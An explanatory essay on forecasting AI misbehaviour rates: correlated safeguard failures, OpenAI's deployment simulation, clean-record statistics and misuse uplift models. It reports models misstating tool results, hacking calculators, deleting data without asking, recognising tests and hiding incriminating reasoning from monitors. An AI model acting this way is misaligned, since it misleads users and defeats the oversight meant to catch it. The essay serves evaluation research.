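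Operators can keep such settings fixed instead of forecasting them, if someone has written down which ones matter. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) lists them for a guarantee about language models that judge other models' outputs. The guarantee holds for one model generating the outputs, one set of sampling settings, one system prompt and one distribution of user prompts. If any of these changes, the developer has to recompute the guarantee on a labelled sample from the new distribution. The prompts may be hostile, and one of the certified datasets consists of attempts to make models break their safety rules, but the guarantee then covers only that mix of attacks.

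### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often rely on several safeguards at once. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates to estimate how often they all fail assumes that their misses are independent. Under that assumption, two safeguards that each miss 1% of dangerous requests would both miss one in 10,000.

Now suppose that 5% of the time conditions are bad for both, perhaps because the requests are in a language that neither handles well, and each then misses half. Both miss a quarter of the requests in those conditions (assuming that their misses are independent once the conditions are given). The joint rate is the average over good and bad conditions:

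0.95 · 0.01 · 0.01 + 0.05 · 0.5 · 0.5 ≈ 0.0126, or about 1.3%.

That is 126 times the original estimate. Part of the rise comes from the individual safeguards getting worse, since each now misses 3.45% of requests overall. But multiplying the updated rates gives 0.12%, which is about a tenth of the actual rate.

The error can also be present from the start, even if every individual measurement is correct. Suppose each of two safeguards misses half of the requests in conditions that occur 2% of the time, and none otherwise. Tests will correctly show that each misses 1% of requests. But both will miss the same request one time in 200, which is 50 times as often as independence predicts.

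Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived the general rule for programs that different people write to the same specification. The probability that two programs both fail on a random input is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of that rate across inputs. In the example with 5% bad conditions, the square is 0.12% and the variance is 1.14%. The failures are independent only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee considered this unlikely in most applications.

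The variance depends on how often the difficult inputs occur, so it changes when usage changes. Two safeguards can be almost independent under the predicted mix of requests but strongly dependent under the actual one.

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. In 1984 the researchers ran every program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independence predicts about 126. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

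Some of the students had made the same mistakes. For example, more than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Knight and Leveson concluded that using several programs may provide less reliability than the multiplication suggests, but not that it is pointless. They also warned that their result might not extend to other applications.

AI models also make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The panel carried about as much information as two independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.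 Their unanimous judgments were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. People often disagree about these items, so the panel might do better on clearer ones.

Measuring how often pairs of models fail together is not enough to predict how often all the models in a group will fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that groups of three or more models can have the same individual error rates and pairwise correlations but different rates of failing all at once. On one mathematics benchmark, all 67 models tested failed together on 5.2% of problems, while the rate predicted from pairwise correlations was about 2%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and errors in the answer key could account for some of them.

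Neither Kohli nor Chen measured safeguards against dangerous requests, so their numbers can't be used directly in a safety case. But their results give reason to doubt that a second AI monitor adds as much protection as multiplying failure rates would suggest. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same concern about methods for making AI systems safe, and recommends more research on methods whose failures are unlikely to coincide with those of the leading ones. It describes its analysis of shared failures as exploratory.

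### Gradual loss and complete loss

A guarantee weakens gradually when familiar cases occur in somewhat different proportions. If M is 1.1, the limit on risk rises by 10%. A developer can allow for such errors. For example, if a system's tested failure rate is one in a million and the required rate is one in 100,000, the system still meets the requirement if dangerous cases become up to ten times as common.

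A margin of this kind gives no protection against missing cases, because the developer never measured how often the system fails on them. To be safe, the developer must assume it always does, so the limit becomes the tested rate plus the share of missing cases. With a tested rate of one in a million and 1% of use missing from the forecast, that is about one in 100 again. More tests of the familiar cases do not lower this limit. The developer has to test the missing cases or make them rarer, for instance by having the system refuse requests unlike any it was tested on.

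A guarantee similarly fails if it wrongly assumes that two safeguards miss independently. If each misses 1% of cases, independence implies that both miss the same case one time in 10,000. Without that assumption, we can only guarantee that both miss no more often than the better one does alone, which is one time in 100, the same as with a single safeguard.

The developer can avoid the assumption by testing the two safeguards together. If none of about 30,000 independent attempts gets past both safeguards, the test supports a joint miss rate of at most one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. But attackers who learn which conditions defeat both safeguards can make those conditions more common than they were in the test.

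## Predicting how often a model will misbehave in use

The formulas above are useful only to a developer who has some idea of how wrong a forecast of use is likely to be. OpenAI has measured this for ChatGPT by forecasting how often a new model would misbehave and comparing the forecasts with the model's behaviour after release. The method works for misbehaviour common enough to appear in a large sample of conversations. For rarer failures, a developer has to forecast something that no test has produced. Engineers of safety-critical software were already arguing about this problem in the 1990s.

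### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's researchers call their method deployment simulation, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets it out in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. From each, keep everything up to and including one of the user's messages, and discard the rest.
2. Give this opening to the new model and have it write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
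3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix a procedure for counting each kind of misbehaviour (in practice, written instructions to another AI model that grades the replies), and record the resulting rates as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

In the failure formula, the old conversations provide the weights Q(x), and the new replies show where the model fails. The developer doesn't have to imagine what people will ask, but must assume they will keep asking much the same things.

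The forecast covers one reply at a time. An opening may contain several earlier exchanges, but the old model wrote the replies in it. If the new model had answered differently from the start, the user might have responded differently too. Simulating further turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour tracked, eleven were content that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as hate or help with violence, and nine were conduct, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. The sample leaves out business accounts, the coding tool Codex, software that calls the models directly and any conversation with an attached file, so the results describe ordinary chat.

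### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI already had a test for forbidden content, built from difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The researchers compared this test with deployment simulation on cases where the real rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of these cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

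Those percentages represent 12 and 7 cases out of 13. The difficult prompts missed six cases, but three of those concerned extremist content, on which every model scored perfectly, so the test could not predict any change. A developer also can't know beforehand which rates will change by that much. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, the counts were 20 and 16.

Forecasting the rates themselves is harder than forecasting their direction. For GPT-5.4 the results were very uneven, as five of the 20 categories show (all figures are per 100,000 replies):

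| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its forecasts for the GPT-5 series. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7. The researchers correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools, which means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result, would triple. They also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but these became more common.

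The simplest alternative to deployment simulation is to forecast that the rate of misbehaviour will not change. The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66, meaning that a result at least this favourable to simulation would occur about two times in three if neither forecast were better). Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average.

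That average includes some large gains and losses. The scoring rule measures how improbable each forecast made the counts that later occurred, so the score depends mostly on common kinds of misbehaviour. Simulation's loss on fabricated facts almost cancelled its gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat. Simulation came closer than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. A developer deciding on a release can never get a warning from a forecast of no change, and so has a reason to run the simulation even if its average score is no better.

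OpenAI revised the scored forecasts after GPT-5.4's release. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The first set predicted better than the difficult prompts did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The revised set initially showed a clear advantage (p = 0.006), but the researchers then found an error in how they had calculated the forecast from the difficult prompts. Correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047, and they do not treat this as confirmation. The forecasts for the earlier models were all retrospective.

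This comparison also cannot reveal cases that the AI grader misses, because the same grader is used for both the forecast and the outcome. If it misses half of all cases, both rates are half as high as they should be, and the forecast still looks accurate. The researchers had validated their graders, but to detect deceptive behaviour the graders read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This works only if that reasoning reveals what the model is trying to do.

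### Where the errors came from

A forecast of this kind can miss because people's conversations have changed since the sample, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate the causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again, this time on openings from its own deployment. Any gap between this second run and GPT-5.4's actual rates comes from the simulated environment, since the conversations now match. Any gap between the second run and the original forecast, which used openings from GPT-5.2's deployment, comes from changes in the conversations. As ratios, the errors multiply:

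forecast / actual = (forecast / second run) · (second run / actual).

These errors can also cancel. If changed conversations double a forecast and the simulated environment halves it, the forecast is right by luck.

Flaws in the simulated environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The worst actual error was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 170 cases per ten million replies, and the observed rate was 3,520. Changes in the conversations can explain a factor of at most 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of only three. The researchers concede that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the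 method in its current form.

They suspect that the main cause was a difference between their system for generating replies and the one that serves ChatGPT's users, which they say they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files, servers and websites, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to predict.

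The researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A third model acted as judge, comparing pairs of real and simulated sessions and trying to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated session in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator lacked these resources, and in 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had them. However, the researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge, and a different one may notice more.

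Changes in conversations caused comparatively little error, which supports using last month's users to predict next month's. Even much older conversations were somewhat useful. The researchers repeated the forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, when the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. WildChat also predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside auditors could make such forecasts without access to private logs, but only OpenAI has the actual rates needed to check them.

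Using more recent data may improve predictions further. The rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than it did between one model and the next. OpenAI's updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers sampled over long periods to allow for seasonal effects, but now think the latest weeks might have been a better choice.

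All of this evidence comes from consecutive models in one product. The people in the sample knew roughly what the old model could do, and asked for that. If a new model can book travel or run a user's computer, the old openings contain few or no such requests, and the ratio limit fails for missing cases like these. The researchers warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to new third-party tools, new applications, world events or "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden additions to what a model can do or act upon.

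### Whether the model can tell

Good test results are weak evidence of how a model will behave in use if it recognises tests and behaves well only in them. Using old conversations helps because most purpose-built tests are easy to recognise. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. OpenAI reports that the model identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious cues such as an exam-style question. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

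The researchers also searched the model's chain of thought for remarks that it might be in an alignment test. They found these in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from conventional alignment tests. The third measure was how often the model reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored. The rate was 0.12% in real use and between 62% and 76% in the alignment tests. The rates in simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures.

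Real use can also look like a test to a model. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant wrote that models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error, or when someone has edited a file since the model last read it. This happens in both real use and simulation, and the participant thought it might explain why suspicion was slightly rarer in simulation.

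### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts, but it has not always managed the fifth step. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts for that model and warned that the method was experimental and sometimes significantly biased. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that by July the simulation had changed too much for a fair comparison between those forecasts and GPT-5.5's actual rates. The forecasts therefore can't count for or against the method, a problem that freezing the measuring procedure is meant to prevent.

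For the July forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, OpenAI simulated the old and new models on the same openings and reported the change between them. If the simulation understates a rate by the same factor for both models, the factor cancels out. In the GPT-5.4 study, the simulated harassment rate was almost the same for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, at 37.6 and 36.5 per 100,000. Applying that change to GPT-5.2's actual rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of about 54, much closer to the observed 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. For sexual content, however, the same correction would have made the forecast worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the actual rate was 110.

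OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. It counted a change as significant at the 10% level and did not correct for testing many categories. With ten categories and no real changes, this method would produce one false positive on average.

In another forecast from the same system card, OpenAI simulated its own staff's coding sessions and predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, more often than the old model. Monitoring of real sessions inside the company then found an increase of similar size. This was easier than forecasting from the old model's sessions alone, because some of the simulated sessions' openings came from a preliminary version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

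OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) forecast less serious misbehaviour from GPT-6 Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged such misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so comparing them with the simulation cannot separate the simulation's effect from differences between models.

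OpenAI also compared the models on only the tasks where neither had voiced such a suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But models may not always write their suspicions down, and according to OpenAI, Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. Other evidence suggests that the simulation was realistic. Astra reasoned about grading and monitoring at almost the same rate as models did in real use, and a judge comparing pairs of sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one in 42.6% of cases. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, and Astra might notice things that it misses.

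METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had anticipated this difficulty in June. It wrote that it could become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR considers this impossible to check with conventional tests before release, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would not expose the problem either if the same monitor counts misbehaviour for both, since both rates would be low and would agree.

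### When a test finds nothing

A sample of conversations can reveal only misbehaviour that occurs in it. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 messages would contain one such case on average, with a 37% chance of containing none.

A clean result still says something about the rate. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

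(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a model that completes 100,000 conversations without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as three in 100,000, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

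The rule can be applied to some of the zero counts in OpenAI's reports. In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor never gave Astra its highest severity rating, which is reserved for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent and the monitor would have caught every case, the rule gives an upper bound of about one in 18,000 on the true rate for such tasks.

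The search for new kinds of misbehaviour sets a weaker limit, because one odd reply in a huge sample is easy to overlook. OpenAI's researchers assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that occurred at least ten times in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. The audit found none, so on those assumptions they could be 95% confident that no new kind occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. Misbehaviour just below that rate would still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

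Aircraft engineers have faced an extreme version of this problem, because regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with tests alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software at such levels. They argued that building several versions of a program does not solve the problem, because no feasible experiment can confirm that the versions fail independently at rates that low.

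Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, partly by asking what a clean record implies about the future. A simple version of the argument starts with someone who considers every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n trials without failure, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the next m trials will also be clean:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

If m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half, so a million clean conversations give about an even chance that the next million will all be clean. They give about a 10% chance that the next nine million will all be clean. Someone who had good reasons before the test to expect a very low failure rate can claim a higher probability. Most of the confidence then comes from those reasons, so a reviewer should spend more time on them than on the test.

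Chatbot developers can run millions of test conversations in a few days, an advantage over aircraft engineers. But a popular chatbot may handle more requests in a day than its developer could ever test.

### Reusing a safe record

A long record of safe operation is hard to build up, so a developer will want to keep relying on it when the pattern of use changes. Bishop and Povyakalo studied a similar problem for protection systems, and the rule of three extends quite easily to this one.

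Divide the requests into kinds. Suppose the record contains nᵢ clean trials of kind i, and let pᵢ be the unknown failure rate for that kind. The chance of a completely clean record is at most e raised to the power −Σ nᵢpᵢ, so with 95% confidence Σ nᵢpᵢ is no more than 3. If kind i will make up a share qᵢ of future use, the future failure rate is Σ qᵢpᵢ. In the worst case that the record allows, all the failures belong to the kind with the largest ratio of future share to past trials. Therefore

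future failure rate ≤ 3 · (largest value of qᵢ / nᵢ).

If the mix stays the same, every ratio is 1/n and the formula becomes the rule of three again.

Suppose the chatbot in the pharmacy example had a clean record of 100,000 conversations, 1,000 of them about combining medicines. The pharmacy's arrival would again raise the limit tenfold, but the developer could bring it back to three in 100,000 with another 9,000 clean conversations on that topic, which is 9% more testing. Like the ratio limit, the formula fails for any kind of request that is missing from the record.

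OpenAI's researchers suggest looking for rare failures with the kind of reweighting that Zhao describes, taking extra samples of the conversations most likely to go wrong. The gain depends on what the developer already knows. Suppose that 1% of conversations look risky, and the developer takes half of a million simulated conversations from that 1%. If the other 99% are harmless and the test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is six in 100 million, fifty times better than with an ordinary random sample. Without that assumption, the failures could all be among the conversations that look harmless. Only half a million trials cover those, so the limit is about six in a million, twice as high as with the ordinary sample. The improvement depends on a prediction about where failures occur, and a developer who uses the smaller figure in a safety case should state and defend that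 prediction.

### Forecasting from near misses

A count of failures does not measure how close the model came to failing. A language model's replies are partly random, so a query that it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this randomness to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate this probability by sampling many replies to the same query, or calculate it directly from the model's word probabilities if the behaviour is producing a particular text.

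Most queries have elicitation probabilities near zero, and much of the risk comes from the few that do not. A larger set of queries will usually contain a worse worst case, and the method predicts how much worse. It first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above a given level should be roughly a straight line:

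ln(share of queries above the score) = a · score + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score. Extreme value theory partly justifies this method, since the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Using a straight line means assuming that the right shape is the Gumbel distribution.

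On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the score by the same amount. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the method predicts that it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, to 2.25 and then 1.69. The forecast is therefore about 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 2% for the worst of 100,000.

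Jones and colleagues tested this on models from Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 series, which newer generations have replaced. They had a language model write many queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, and used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

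The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If this figure covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. But many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

A deployment can also be dangerous when no single query is. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each query once, the chance of at least one bad reply is

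1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing misbehavior, the chance of at least one instance is 63%. Forecasts of this overall chance from 1,000 test queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for forecasts based on a bell curve.

In those experiments the unwanted behaviour was one specific sentence, which takes little compute to measure but is not quite what a developer cares about. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and looked for a telltale word. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of attempts. In another experiment they varied the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play, and forecast how likely the model would be to choose actions such as seeking power under the worst of those instructions.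 The average error was five percentage points. The questions were synthetic and multiple-choice, and the model might act differently when it has more freedom.

Nobody can check such a forecast at the scale of a real deployment before release. The largest deployments in the study were about 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six powers of ten, twice as many as any extrapolation they tested. The method also works only if some queries in the test come close to causing a failure. If one query in ten million always causes a failure and no other query comes close, the ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 will not reveal it.

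This method's forecast premise is that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this premise but did not study what happens when it is false. The ratio limit partly handles that case. A developer who knows M, the largest factor by which any kind of query becomes more common, can read the forecast for M · n queries instead of n. In the example above, with M equal to 10, the figure for 10,000 queries would be 2% instead of 0.6%. If attackers adapt to the model, the developer has no value of M to use.

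## Predicting what attackers, users and operators will do

Attackers adapt to a system's defences, so a developer who wants to quantify the risk they pose has to predict how many people will attack, how long they will persist and how far they will get. Developers have to make similar predictions about users and operators, just as a bank must guess how borrowers will respond to its interest rates and an aircraft manufacturer must guess how pilots will respond to a fault.

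### The uplift model

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turn such predictions into a number. (This is a different team from the one that wrote *Safety Cases*.) Their hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The model estimates the assistant's uplift, which is the expected harm it adds each year:

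1. Draw a curve p₀(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds after someone has spent time t on it without the assistant.
2. Estimate f(t), the distribution of the time people will spend. Average the curve over this distribution, then multiply by the number of attempts a year, a, and the expected damage per success, D. The result is the baseline risk, a · D · ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt. (The paper prints the next step's curve in this formula, but its definitions call for p₀.)
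3. Draw a second curve, p₁(t), for people who have the assistant without its safeguards.
4. Shift that curve to allow for the time that safeguards cost. At Q harmful requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the extra time. The shifted curve p₂ satisfies p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q).
5. Calculate the risk again with p₂ and subtract the baseline:

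uplift = a · D · ∫ [p₂(t) − p₀(t)] f(t) dt.

In this model the safeguards don't have to be unbreakable. They have to cost more time than most people are willing to spend.

The inputs come from different places:

| Input | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts a year, a | Expert forecast |
| Time people will spend, f | Expert forecast |
| Damage per success, D | Expert judgement |
| Success curve without the assistant, p₀ | Expert judgement |
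| Success curve without safeguards, p₁ | Expert judgement, using tests of the assistant's capabilities |
| Harmful requests a day, Q | Expert judgement, using the same tests |
| Extra time that safeguards cost, E | Measured with a red team, then adjusted and extrapolated |

Only the last is mainly a measurement, and it also contains a forecast. The safety case claims that red team members are, on average, more competent than individual novices. But after release, a much larger group can look for weaknesses and share what they find, and its most skilled members may outperform the average red team member.

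### When more attackers persist

This example and its numbers are invented. Suppose 100 people a year attempt something that would cause $1 billion of damage. The developer predicts that 98 of them will give up after a month and two will persist for a year. Without the assistant, a month's work has no chance of success and a year's work has a one in 1,000 chance. With an unprotected assistant, each month's work has a one in 1,000 chance. The safeguards use up eight months of an attacker's time, which leaves a persistent attacker four useful months and a four in 1,000 chance. The developer will release the assistant if it adds no more than $10 million a year in expected damage.

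| Expected damage a year | Two persist | Ten persist |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | $2 million | $10 million |
| With the assistant and its safeguards | $8 million | $40 million |
| Added by the assistant | $6 million | $30 million |
| Added if it had no safeguards | $120 million | $200 million |

If ten people persist instead of two, the assistant adds three times the permitted damage. The developer correctly counted the attempts and measured the safeguards, but misjudged whether eight people in 100 would persist. Without safeguards, the same mistake would have raised the added damage by only two-thirds, because most of it would have come from the people who give up early. When safeguards stop those people, the remaining risk depends almost entirely on the people who persist.

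Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. Two of these are that a fixed number of attempts occur each year and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. The model therefore leaves out anyone who tries because the assistant exists. Suppose its release raises the number of persistent attackers from two to four. The baseline stays at $2 million, because the two new attackers would not have tried without the assistant, but the risk with the assistant rises to $16 million. The assistant now adds $14 million, even though two was the right number of attackers for a world without it. A developer can allow for this by assuming more attempts in the world with the assistant, but must again use judgement to decide how many more.

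### One month at a time

Nobody can forecast attackers' behaviour well for a whole deployment, so the safety case relies on a shorter forecast that the developer keeps renewing. A red team keeps testing the safeguards after release, and the developer feeds the results into the uplift model. The developer then argues that the estimated risk will stay below the threshold for the next month, even if the safeguards suddenly stop working, and that it can correct the deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise. The correction may be a better safeguard or, in extreme cases, restricted access. If both claims hold, the risk never passes the threshold.

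Clymer and colleagues support the first claim with a simulation. Attempts begin at random times, and at a chosen moment the safeguards fail completely. Anyone partway through an attempt keeps their progress and continues faster with the unprotected assistant. Averaged over many runs with example inputs, the yearly rate of harm took three months to cross the threshold, so a month was quick enough. They call the one-month figure arbitrary, and a real developer would have to work out its own.

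The three months are available only because attempts take a long time. If a failure of the safeguards let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a one-month correction would be too slow, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. That month also starts only when the developer notices the problem, which leaves the red team two months to find a weakness that attackers may already be using.

The simulation also assumes that the failure does not change how many attempts people make or when they make them. That seems doubtful if the failure becomes public. People who start because of the news would still need time to succeed, which gives the developer some protection, but more people would be partway through an attempt when the correction arrived.

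The red team also measures only the safeguards. If ten attackers persist instead of two, the test results stay the same and give the developer no reason to act. Clymer and colleagues say that developers should keep revisiting their assumptions and threat models. But to correct their estimate of how many attackers persist, developers need evidence about attackers, such as a count of accounts that keep returning with suspicious requests.

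### Why people are not like the weather

Releasing an AI system, or changing its rules, gives people a reason to behave differently, and data collected beforehand may not show how.

Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas objected to the common practice of estimating from past data how households and firms behave, then holding that behaviour fixed while simulating a new government policy. People's decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the behaviour that the simulation holds fixed.

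One of his examples concerns inflation. A seller whose price rises can't tell at once whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are going up, so sellers tend to produce more when inflation is higher than they expected:

output above trend = k · (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose k is 0.5 and people have come to expect 2% inflation. In past data, years with 5% inflation will have output 1.5% above trend. That gain falls to zero once people expect 5%, so a government would be mistaken if it concluded from the data that a permanent rate of 5% would keep output 1.5% above trend.

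Lucas thought the models' short-term forecasts were good and likely to improve, but he denied that this success was evidence about what would happen under a different policy. By the same reasoning, a developer's success in predicting next month's requests to an existing chatbot is not evidence about how people would use a much more capable one.

He also rejected the idea that short forecasts avoid the problem because people adjust slowly. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, for example, people immediately start spending a larger share of their remaining income. How much such adjustments matter in a given case is an empirical question, and Keynesian economists later disputed that these adjustments explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. But we can't assume that a one-month forecast of attackers' behavior is reliable just because it is short.

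### Predictions that change their own data

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of this effect for machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when someone deploys a model with parameters θ. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on a case Z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

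θ* minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over all θ, when Z is drawn from D(θ*).

When a model θ* is stable, no other model does better on the data that results from using it. If the bank retrains θ* on that data, it gets the same model back.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the default rate is 4% plus half of whatever rate the bank predicts. A prediction of 4% leads to a rate of 6%. The bank retrains and predicts 6%, which leads to 7%, and then predicts 7%, which leads to 7.5%. The predictions approach 8%, where the predicted and actual rates match. If each predicted point instead added 1.5 points, the rate would go from 4% to 10% to 19% and keep climbing.

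Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The loss must also be smooth and strongly convex. Roughly, β limits how fast its slope can change, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, as in the bank example, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1.

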